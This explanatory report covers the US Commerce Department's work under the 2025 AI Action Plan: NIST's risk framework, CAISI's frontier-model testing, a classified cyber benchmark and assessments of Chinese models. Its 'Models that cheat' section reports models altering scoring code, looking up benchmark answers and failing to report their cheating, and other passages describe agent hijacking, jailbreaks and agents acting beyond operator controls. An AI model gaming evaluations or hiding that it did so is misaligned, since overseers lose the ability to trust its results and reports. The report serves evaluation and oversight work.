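# The Commerce Department's tasks under America's AI Action Plan of July 2025

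## What did the plan ask of Commerce, and has NIST rewritten its risk framework?

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It sets out the Trump administration's intentions for artificial intelligence under three "pillars": faster innovation, infrastructure such as data centres and power supply, and diplomacy and security abroad. The House Science Committee (2026) noted in a paper for a January hearing that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) coordinated the plan. The plan contains more than 90 recommendations for federal agencies, a large share of them for the Department of Commerce.

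Commerce is a collection of fairly separate agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurement methods and voluntary standards, and does not regulate anyone. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, tests AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls, while the International Trade Administration promotes American exports. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy. NIST has the longest list of tasks. In slides for its outside advisory committee, NIST (2026) counted over 25 actions that name it directly.

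CAISI has had three names. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from the name and announced a "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" centre, in a statement on the Department of Commerce's *Artificial Intelligence* page. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) where they had written AI. The order did not change the legal definition of AI, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026). An "SI system" in a recent NIST document is therefore any AI system, and need not surpass humans at anything. The centre's main duties are still voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests of security risks,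 according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page. The plan and most of the record of the centre's work use the name CAISI.

### What force the plan has

Every item in the plan appears under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions", according to the copy in AGORA, a public database of AI policy documents (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). These recommendations bind no company and create no budget, but they matter because agency heads answer to the president. The White House chose its verbs with some care. NIST is to "revise" its risk framework but only to "consider developing" a guideline on deepfakes. Commerce is to "develop" new controls on parts for chipmaking machines but only to "explore" location checks on chips.

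Presidential directives soon gave some items firmer backing. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* describes three executive orders that the president issued with the plan. One limits federal agencies to buying language models that meet tests of accuracy and ideological neutrality, another speeds up data-centre construction, and the third sets up Commerce's programme for exporting American AI. None of the three deals with the risk framework. A later presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directed agencies to draw up a roadmap for high-security computing, according to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026).

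A few of the plan's tasks have received funding. The National Science Foundation announced a $400 million network of automated laboratories, a task on which the White House had named NIST as a partner. But NIST's budget officials reported a $13.25 million cut to the agency's core internal research account, according to its *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology Minutes* (2026). The proposed chip controls will not bind exporters until BIS issues a rule. According to the Wilson Center, by late August 2026 the administration had made no major revision to the controls it inherited on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

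### The smaller tasks

NIST has been most productive where the task was to write guidance. The White House wanted guidelines that would let federal agencies run their own evaluations of AI systems "for their distinct missions and operations". Early in 2026 NIST released draft practices for automated evaluations, along with papers on statistical models and on monitoring AI after release. In August it added *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for planning tests across different uses. On 24 November, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), it requested comments on a further draft about evaluating uplift, the difference that access to an AI system makes to what a person can do. In July NIST also unveiled a platform that will grade models on exclusive data in selected areas (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*,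 2026).

Some of NIST's work only loosely matches the assignment. NIST counts the automated-evaluation practices towards the task of helping federal agencies, but the goal on the same slide is guidelines for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The White House also asked for meetings on evaluation at least twice a year under CAISI. NIST lists a webinar series for that item, from a different unit, its Information Technology Laboratory. The first session drew over 1,700 registrations, but a webinar is less substantial than a working meeting between agencies and researchers.

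For secure data centres, NIST planned to hold a workshop, find the gaps in existing standards, draft a baseline standard with stricter add-ons, and then publish a set of security controls. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft dated 27 July, covers the gap analysis and adds basic recommendations. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, treats that draft as implementing the plan's call for new technical standards. This overstates what the draft does, because NIST has yet to produce the baseline standard.

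NIST has gone further on incident response. More than 400 people attended its workshop in May 2026, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report on 2 November. The report covers both attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. The next step is to update NIST's general guide to cybersecurity incidents. In October, NIST had already issued ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is aimed chiefly at organisations that train or test AI agents on long tasks with little supervision. It introduces the term "SI control incident" for cases in which an agent takes significant actions that no operator or attacker instructed and that break the operator's controls.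 Developers are to monitor for such incidents, keep evidence, shut the activity down, check containment before resuming, and notify the government.

The deepfake task grew out of a NIST project called Guardians of Forensic Evidence. Examiners who testify in court about whether a recording is genuine have no standard American guidelines and little basis for trusting commercial detection tools. NIST planned to form a pilot group of forensic specialists, consult Secret Service examiners, and release a first kit of tools, data and a benchmark in September 2026.

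Two other tasks have no clear public result. NTIA was to bring people together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis were to study AI's effect on jobs and wages with data they already collect, such as the Census survey that tracks how many firms use AI. NIST was also to help create a financial market in computing power, so that a university or startup could buy it without a long contract. The Wilson Center found no such federal market, though the chipmaker Nvidia and six financial institutions announced preliminary agreements on private financing in August 2026.

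| Chapter | Commerce's task | Delivered by early December 2026, unless dated |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Revise the NIST risk framework | No public draft |
| Innovation | Test Chinese models for party narratives and censorship | CAISI has published findings on DeepSeek |
| Innovation | Spread open-weight models among smaller firms (NTIA) | No clear public result |
| Innovation | Study AI and the labour market (Census, Bureau of Economic Analysis) | No clear public result |
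| Innovation | Set standards and measure productivity by industry | Pilots under design in manufacturing and cybersecurity; roundtables on health, finance and education (March, NIST) |
| Innovation | Publish evaluation guidance for agencies | Several papers, the main ones in draft |
| Innovation | Consider a deepfake guideline and benchmark | First kit scheduled for September |
| Infrastructure | Refocus chip subsidies and bring AI into chipmaking | Amended research solicitation that covers AI-enabled design and manufacturing (August, Wilson Center) |
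| Infrastructure | Set standards for high-security data centres | Draft threat and gap analysis |
| Infrastructure | Add AI to incident response | Workshop report and ten voluntary practices |
| Diplomacy and security | Gather full-stack export packages: hardware, models, software and services together | 78 applications; no priority packages named (August, Wilson Center) |
| Diplomacy and security | Tighten chip controls and their enforcement | No major revision of the controls (August, Wilson Center) |
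| Diplomacy and security | Test frontier models for national security risks | Agreements with developers and a joint federal task force |
| Diplomacy and security | Assess adversaries' models | CAISI assessments of several Chinese models |

### The risk framework and its revision

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, or AI RMF, is voluntary guidance on finding and handling the risks of AI systems. Congress called for it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST published version 1.0 on 26 January 2023 after three workshops and two public drafts. The White House asked for one change, to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

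NIST had published no revised framework, and no draft of one, by early December 2026, more than 16 months after the request. In March it listed the revision under "Looking Ahead". In June NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page described version 1.0 as "being revised", and in August its resource site still had a notice that a new version was in progress. Over the same period, NIST released several longer and more technical documents for comment. Either the revision involves more than changing a few words, or it has not been a priority.

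NIST has meanwhile kept building on the 2023 text. On 7 April 2026 it released a concept note for a "profile" on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. A profile applies the framework to one setting, and this one is to point operators to specific risk practices for when they take on AI tools. The August draft on evaluation also starts from the framework's call for systematic testing. NIST's AI topic page still linked to the AI RMF and the concept note at the end of September 2026, even under its new title, *Super intelligence* (2017).

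The framework's core consists of four functions. Take a bank that wants software to screen loan applications.

- **Govern** covers the organisation as a whole. The bank decides who answers for the system, what risks it will accept, and how staff raise problems.
- **Map** sets the context. The bank works out what the software is for, whom it affects and how it could go wrong, for instance by rejecting people with short credit histories.
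- **Measure** turns those risks into tests, such as comparing error rates between groups of applicants.
- **Manage** is the response. The bank fixes the software, restricts its use, accepts the remaining risk or drops the project.

Governing applies throughout the other three functions, and most users start with mapping once governing is in place. NIST does not present the functions as a checklist or a fixed sequence. They are meant to help make AI systems trustworthy. NIST expects a trustworthy system to be accurate, reliable, safe, and able to withstand attacks and faults. Someone must be accountable for what it does, and its users should be able to find out how it works and what its results mean. It should also protect privacy and treat people fairly, which includes controlling harmful bias.

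### What the deletions would reach

Diversity, equity and inclusion is the easiest of the three subjects to find in version 1.0. The third category under Govern prioritizes "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" in handling AI risks, and a subcategory under it recommends that a diverse team inform decisions. In AGORA's copy, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), section 3.7 ties fairness to "concerns for equality and equity", and section 5 recommends diverse teams because they can find problems that others miss.

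The words "misinformation" and "climate change" do not appear in the framework's executive summary, its chapter on trustworthiness or its introduction to the core. NIST comes closest to climate when it mentions harm to "the environment, and the planet" in the summary and, in one item under Measure, asks organisations to assess the environmental impact of training and running models.

NIST addresses both subjects much more explicitly in a separate document, the generative AI profile it published in July 2024 for systems that produce text, images and other content. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), the profile's risks include "information integrity", which covers large-scale misinformation and disinformation campaigns, and "environmental impacts", which covers the carbon emissions of training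 and running models. The profile also lists harmful bias as a separate risk.

The effect depends largely on how NIST interprets its instruction. NIST's notice describes the task as revising "the NIST AI RMF (1.0)". Taken literally, that means rewording one Govern category and perhaps a few sentences about teams and equity. The bank in the example would still test its software for unequal error rates, because a separate item under Measure covers fairness and bias. If NIST also applies the deletions to the profile, it could remove two whole categories of risk. A company working through the shortened list would then have no prompt to ask whether its chatbot makes propaganda easier to produce, or how much power its model uses.

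### The dispute over the deletions

The White House's reason, given in the plan's section on free speech and American values, was that AI will shape how people learn, work and follow the news, so government policy should not interfere with free expression, and the AI that agencies buy should reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas". The worry about listing misinformation as a risk has some basis. People disagree in good faith about what counts as misinformation, and once a federal standards body lists it, a cautious company may suppress lawful opinions to look responsible.

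The reason fits the other two subjects less well. A recommendation about who sits on a risk team does not restrict what a model may output, although it is plainly the kind of diversity measure that the administration opposes. The environmental passages concern electricity and carbon emissions and have no evident connection with speech.

One objection to the deletions is that real harms would go unmeasured. The framework's design gives this some support, because several items under Measure apply to risks "as identified in the MAP function", so a risk that nobody maps goes untested. Large companies with their own specialists would probably notice the missing risks anyway. Smaller organisations, which use the framework because they lack such specialists, are more likely to check only the risks it lists.

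Defenders can answer that the deletions leave most duties in place. Lenders must obey fair-lending law whatever NIST writes, and "harmful bias" is not among the terms that the White House wants removed. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide for compliance staff, predicts that the four functions will survive intact, which is probably right, though there is no draft to confirm it. The appeal to existing law works well for discrimination in lending or hiring, but it is much weaker for misinformation and carbon emissions, where American companies often have no comparable duty.

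The AI RMF is voluntary, and anyone who prefers the 2023 version can keep using it, but revisions matter more now that states have begun to write NIST's guidance into law. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires those who let AI control critical infrastructure to have a risk policy that takes account of the latest version of the AI RMF or a recognised alternative. Because both statutes refer to the latest version, an edit by NIST would change the guidance they refer to without a vote in either legislature.

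## How does Commerce test American frontier models for national security risks?

The White House wanted the government to do some of the testing of the most capable American models, whereas NIST's risk framework leaves testing to whoever builds or uses an AI system. The plan told CAISI to lead evaluations of frontier models in partnership with their developers, covering cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. CAISI was to build and update the tests with national security agencies and research institutions. The plan also told agencies, including NIST, to recruit leading AI researchers.

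The centre's current mandate is worded slightly more narrowly. NIST directs it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This could also cover nuclear, radiological and explosive risks, though it doesn't name them.

### An evaluation step by step

An evaluation starts with a voluntary agreement, since no federal law requires developers to let CAISI test their models. OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. Meta, which also builds large models, was not among the five.

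The agreements cover tests before a model's release, assessment afterwards, and joint research. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST did not name the models.

The developer then gives CAISI access, often to a version with safeguards reduced or removed. If a model refuses to look for flaws in a power company's software, it may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but be blocked by its training or an outside filter. Switching off the filters that screen requests and replies helps evaluators tell which. Evaluators want to measure the model's full capability because users regularly find ways around safeguards, and a thief who copied the model could remove them. The result is closer to an upper limit than to what an ordinary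 customer would get, so evaluators also need to attack the product with its safeguards on.

CAISI did work of that second kind with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. Its staff looked for security weaknesses in the companies' systems and ways to get around their safeguards, and the companies used the findings to make fixes. NIST presented the work as a response to the plan's call to collaborate with leading American developers. CAISI has also drawn on public competitions in which outsiders devise new attacks on AI models, as NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* describes.

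The two main kinds of task are question sets, for instance on chemistry, and agent tasks, in which the model uses tools over many steps to fix a program or find a security flaw. Cyber evaluators often use "capture the flag" exercises, where they hide a piece of text behind a security flaw and the model scores by retrieving it.

That kind of exercise is easy to score automatically. Open-ended answers are harder to score, and evaluators must write marking rules that an expert or another model can apply. Those rules are far from settled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft released early in 2026, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

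Developers can use the test results, which may never be published, to improve their products, but the agreements leave any changes up to them. Experts from other agencies may take part in the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, although CAISI's own job is to lead the unclassified ones.

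### Chemistry questions and human uplift

On 28 October 2026 the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it developed with CAISI under a February 2025 research agreement. The government chose chemistry as the first subject. Earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests, while DualChem has 600 ambiguous questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, where the same procedure might yield a useful material or a dangerous one. Experts selected the questions and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

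Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. They were generally right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. Their judgements of how dangerous a question was differed significantly from the experts'. They also answered most of the questions they recognised as potentially dual-use. Scale's researchers did not find more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, although they had expected to.

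The result on refusals is more useful to a safety tester than the accuracy score. It suggests that the models' safeguards do not weigh risk against benefit, at least in ambiguous cases. A score of 50% is hard to interpret without a comparison group, such as novices who have only a search engine. A high rate of answering is not bad in itself, because most people who ask about synthesis are students or working chemists.

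Scale keeps the questions private so that models cannot learn them in advance. The company has a commercial interest in this approach. Its policy chief, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that Scale could easily build similar tests for any subject the government cares about, and that the government would interpret the results and make policy decisions.

Even a perfect score on DualChem would not prove that a model makes a novice more dangerous. The novice might find the same facts in a textbook, or know the facts and still fail in the laboratory. CAISI's draft SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, deals with this harder measurement, and NIST is taking comments on it until 22 February 2027. Researchers commonly measure uplift with an experiment. They assign volunteers at random to work with or without the model, give both groups the same task, and subtract:

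uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

A study of weapons risks has to give volunteers a harmless task in place of the real one. Suppose 40% of the volunteers with the model succeed, against 25% of those with only the internet, an uplift of 15 percentage points. With 20 people in each group, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is also about 15 points, so the model may have made no difference. With 200 in each group, the standard error drops below 5 points, and chance is unlikely to explain the uplift. A study of that size takes time and money, and developers may well have released a better model before it ends.

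### Models that cheat

Models sometimes score well in ways the evaluator never intended. A NIST write-up from December 2025 collected examples from other testers. The research group METR saw models alter the code that scored them. Scale found models looking up benchmark answers online, and when Scale blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, their performance fell by about 15%. Users of a popular programming test caught agents reading the later history of a software project, which contained the fix they were supposed to write. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, and some leading models cheated on most of them.

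CAISI counts a solution as cheating if it defeats the evaluator's purpose, whether or not the model broke a stated rule or "understood" that it was doing something wrong. This definition suits measurement, because a model that finds the solution to a hacking exercise online has not shown that it can break into a system with no published solution. Cheating also makes comparisons unfair, because a model that sticks to the intended task gets a lower score. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, explains that CAISI has built a tool to search the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating.

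Newer models still try to cheat on evaluations. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI's British counterpart, reported that all five models it had tested for cheating had attempted it during capture-the-flag exercises, according to CyberScoop. Three were versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and two were versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked, the models did not reliably report their cheating, and their written reasoning often showed no trace of it. Evaluators therefore have to check what a model did instead of relying on its own account.

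### The classified tests under Executive Order 14409

The Action Plan put CAISI in charge of evaluating cyber risks. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which moved an important part of that work to other agencies. The order calls for a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. A model that passes a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government then asks its developer for up to 30 days of access before the first release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

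Commerce only advises on the design of this benchmark. The Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security lead the design, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The order does not change the arrangements for chemical and biological testing.

A second part of the order called for a voluntary framework to govern early access. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that companies were asked for "previews" of powerful models. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House met its 1 August deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen them. It also withheld the testing metrics and the start date, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details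 under wraps*. On 4 August officials went through the framework with more than ten companies, and participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting. CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the threshold secret, because a developer who knew it could tune a model to score just below it, and an adversary would learn which abilities worry the NSA most. Neither reason explains why the start date or the rules for choosing trusted partners should be secret. The Federation of American Scientists also objects that nobody outside the NSA's process can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres with secure facilities act as independent assessors, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. It also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Independent assessment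 would add delay and expense, though the proposed centres already work under defence contracts.

The framework does not apply to open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had argued against early restrictions on such models, saying that they widen competition and help defenders. The exemption is awkward for security because a developer can withdraw or patch a closed model after release but cannot recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

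It is also debatable how voluntary the arrangement is. By its own terms, the order does not create a mandatory licence or approval. But in mid-June, 高 reported, BIS used an export-control directive to make Anthropic take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners whom officials approved one by one. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called this "soft compliance", in which a company cannot really refuse once the White House sees a security risk. Five Democratic senators asked the White House for its evaluation criteria and questioned the basis for the action against Anthropic. CAISI's agreements seem milder, but developers now negotiate them knowing that BIS, another part of Commerce, can take a model off the market.

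### What CAISI stopped publishing

NIST lists CAISI assessments of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, GLM-5.2 in July 2026 and GLM-5.3 in September. The October practices on incidents and the November draft on uplift followed. The Associated Press's report on 8 November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026) is wrong if taken literally.

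The same story includes a narrower and more plausible version of the claim. In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped releasing reports on how safely "certain AI systems" performed. The assessments of Chinese models continued, so the halt probably concerned American ones, or research that CAISI had not yet announced. CAISI had no regular series on American models that the halt could have interrupted.

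CAISI appears to have published no full evaluation of an American model since the Action Plan came out in July 2025. None of the short descriptions in NIST's list since then names one, although a summer 2026 entry on joint work with the UK institute does not name any model. American models have appeared in CAISI's public work mainly for comparison with Chinese ones. The centre was more open under its old name, when it and the UK institute published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024.

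Developers have good reasons to want some confidentiality, since a detailed report on an unreleased model could reveal trade secrets or show attackers where the safeguards are weak. But CAISI could publish a summary after release without the dangerous details, as it did in 2024. British officials published their findings on cheating by five American models the same summer that Congress asked CAISI about its missing reports.

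### Leadership, money and the White House

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and fired him within days. Chris Fall had the job by early May and resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. The centre has lost other staff too, although the plan called for recruiting leading researchers.

CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what the British institute receives, according to the Associated Press. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year, including overheads, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company that CAISI tests has obvious reasons to want a capable and friendly evaluator, but the request also suggests that developers find the tests useful.

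The White House has taken a more direct part in running the centre. Around April, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to co-manage it. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to the two men, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a story by The Information. The Associated Press wrote in November that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed current or former officials, and neither describes a formal transfer of CAISI out of Commerce.

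Supporters of the change expect it to give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more funding. A White House official told The Information that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions because coordination with Commerce had been poor. This is a fair point, since those decisions have included, since June, which companies may use a new model and when, and a small office inside NIST could easily be left out of them.

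Critics fear that political appointees will soften or bury findings that embarrass the AI industry, including those about bioweapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope is for such institutions to have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. CAISI was never fully insulated from politics, since Lutnick, a cabinet member, renamed it and rewrote its priorities in 2025. Its mandate also contains a conflict of interest, because NIST has it both test American models and defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

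There is no public evidence that anyone in the White House has altered a finding, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing if someone had, because no recent evaluations of American models are public. More staff and better access to decision-makers would help CAISI do its tests, but outsiders would still struggle to notice altered findings unless it also published results on American models.

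## What has Commerce found about Chinese models?

CAISI discloses much more about Chinese models than about American ones. In the plan's passage on free speech, the White House told CAISI to test frontier models from China for Communist Party talking points and censorship. In the chapter on diplomacy and security, it also asked for a broader assessment of adversaries' models, including how capable they are, how widely people use them, and what security flaws or foreign influence they could bring.

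Between September 2025 and September 2026, CAISI published six assessments covering eight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Since May 2026, it has estimated that the best Chinese models are four to eight months behind the best American ones, depending on the date and the skill. Only the first two assessments dealt with Chinese Communist Party talking points. NIST had listed no further assessment of a Chinese model by early December 2026.

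### The six assessments

The first, published on 30 September 2025, compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI ran 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other agencies. The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking.

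DeepSeek's models did worst on security. CAISI tested for agent hijacking, in which an outsider plants instructions that divert a model from its user's task. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were about 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow such instructions. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its safeguards, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

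Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking that November. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but "only a modest improvement" on V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. The scores are more mixed. Kimi K2 Thinking and V3.1 both scored 40% on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, far below GPT-5's 73.5%. But on CVE-Bench, another hacking benchmark, Kimi scored 50.5% to V3.1's 36.7%. It also narrowly beat GPT-5 on one set of competition mathematics problems. Adoption was low at first, with a tenth as many downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in its first month as R1 had in its own.

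CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five areas: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro was close to the best American models in science and mathematics, but far behind them in hacking and abstract reasoning.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows that not all Chinese models have weak security. None of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. It resisted an automated search for new attacks longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as closed American ones. Its safeguards depended heavily on how evaluators framed a request. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that involved developing an attack without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI treats these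 results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals altogether.

Less than a week after that report came out, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of Moonshot AI's model. They put Kimi K3 in a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to attack. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run company would be a harder target. The assessment is also narrower than the other reports, because the model's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run and they estimated its overall hacking ability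 from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In an assessment on 17 September, CAISI described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model yet for hacking and put it around four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

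| Model | Published | Capability | Other main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | Behind the best American model on almost all benchmarks | 94% of malicious requests answered under a jailbreak (American models: 8%) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | Best Chinese model so far, but behind leading American ones | Agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
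| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | About eight months behind overall | Cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2 | 17 July 2026 | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier; in hacking, to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier | No successful hijackings by public attacks |
| Kimi K3 | 23 July 2026 | Reached step 17 of 32 in a simulated attack (best American models: 28.5; GLM-5.2: 11) | Safeguards did not prevent hacking tasks |
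| GLM-5.3 | 17 September 2026 | About four months behind in hacking | Most capable open-weight model for hacking so far |

### The test for party narratives

CAISI asks a model a set of questions, each paired with a list of Communist Party talking points that an answer might repeat, and checks which of them the answer agrees with. The "CCP alignment score" is the percentage of talking points the answer agrees with, averaged over the questions. If a question had four talking points and the answer agreed with one, that question would count as 25%.

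CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking the questions in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic. It put the same questions to GPT-5, R1-0528 and a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Kimi agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, similar to R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It agreed with 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. The English score is probably the most relevant to the plan's concern about American users, while the Chinese score matters more for people who read the news or do research in Chinese, wherever they live.

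In the first report, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models did. The 26% cannot be compared with that result, because CAISI enlarged both the set of questions and the list of talking points between the two reports. CAISI ran both Kimi and R1-0528 on the larger set, so their scores can be compared directly.

The score is a rough measure of censorship. A model that refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre would repeat no talking points about it, so it could withhold a great deal and still score low under CAISI's definition. The score also depends heavily on who writes the list of talking points. Some party talking points are false, but others are selective or a matter of opinion, and a model could agree with one of those for reasons unrelated to censorship.

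CAISI seems to have dropped the narrative test after 2025. The V4 Pro evaluation covers five areas, none of them censorship. The GLM-5.2 report covers only capabilities, security and safeguards, and the reports on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are about hacking. CAISI has not given a reason. It is a small office, and hacking by open-weight models became more urgent in 2026. But the White House listed the narrative test as a separate task, and several of the strongest Chinese models have come out since CAISI last reported a result from it. CAISI has also published no findings on hidden backdoors, which the plan named as a possible danger of adversaries' systems. The hijacking tests look for weaknesses that outsiders could exploit, not for anything a developer might have planted.

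### How CAISI arrives at "eight months behind"

The lag estimate bears on the argument over how far chip controls hold China back, so it matters how CAISI calculates it. The method is item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question from the same set of answers. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. The chance that a model solves a task is

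p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a curve that rises from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are e^(θ − δ), so a fixed gain in ability always multiplies the odds by the same factor.

A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the scores. For the V4 Pro report, CAISI used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, weighting the five areas equally. It then converted ability to a scale on which 400 points mean a tenfold change in the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, a difference of 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, a success rate of about 93%.

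How much this gap affects success rates depends on the difficulty of the task. On tasks where V4 Pro succeeds 10% of the time, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a success rate of about 61%. But GPT-5.5 can gain less than three percentage points on tasks where V4 Pro succeeds 97% of the time, so the two models look almost equal on high-school mathematics competitions, which both have nearly mastered.

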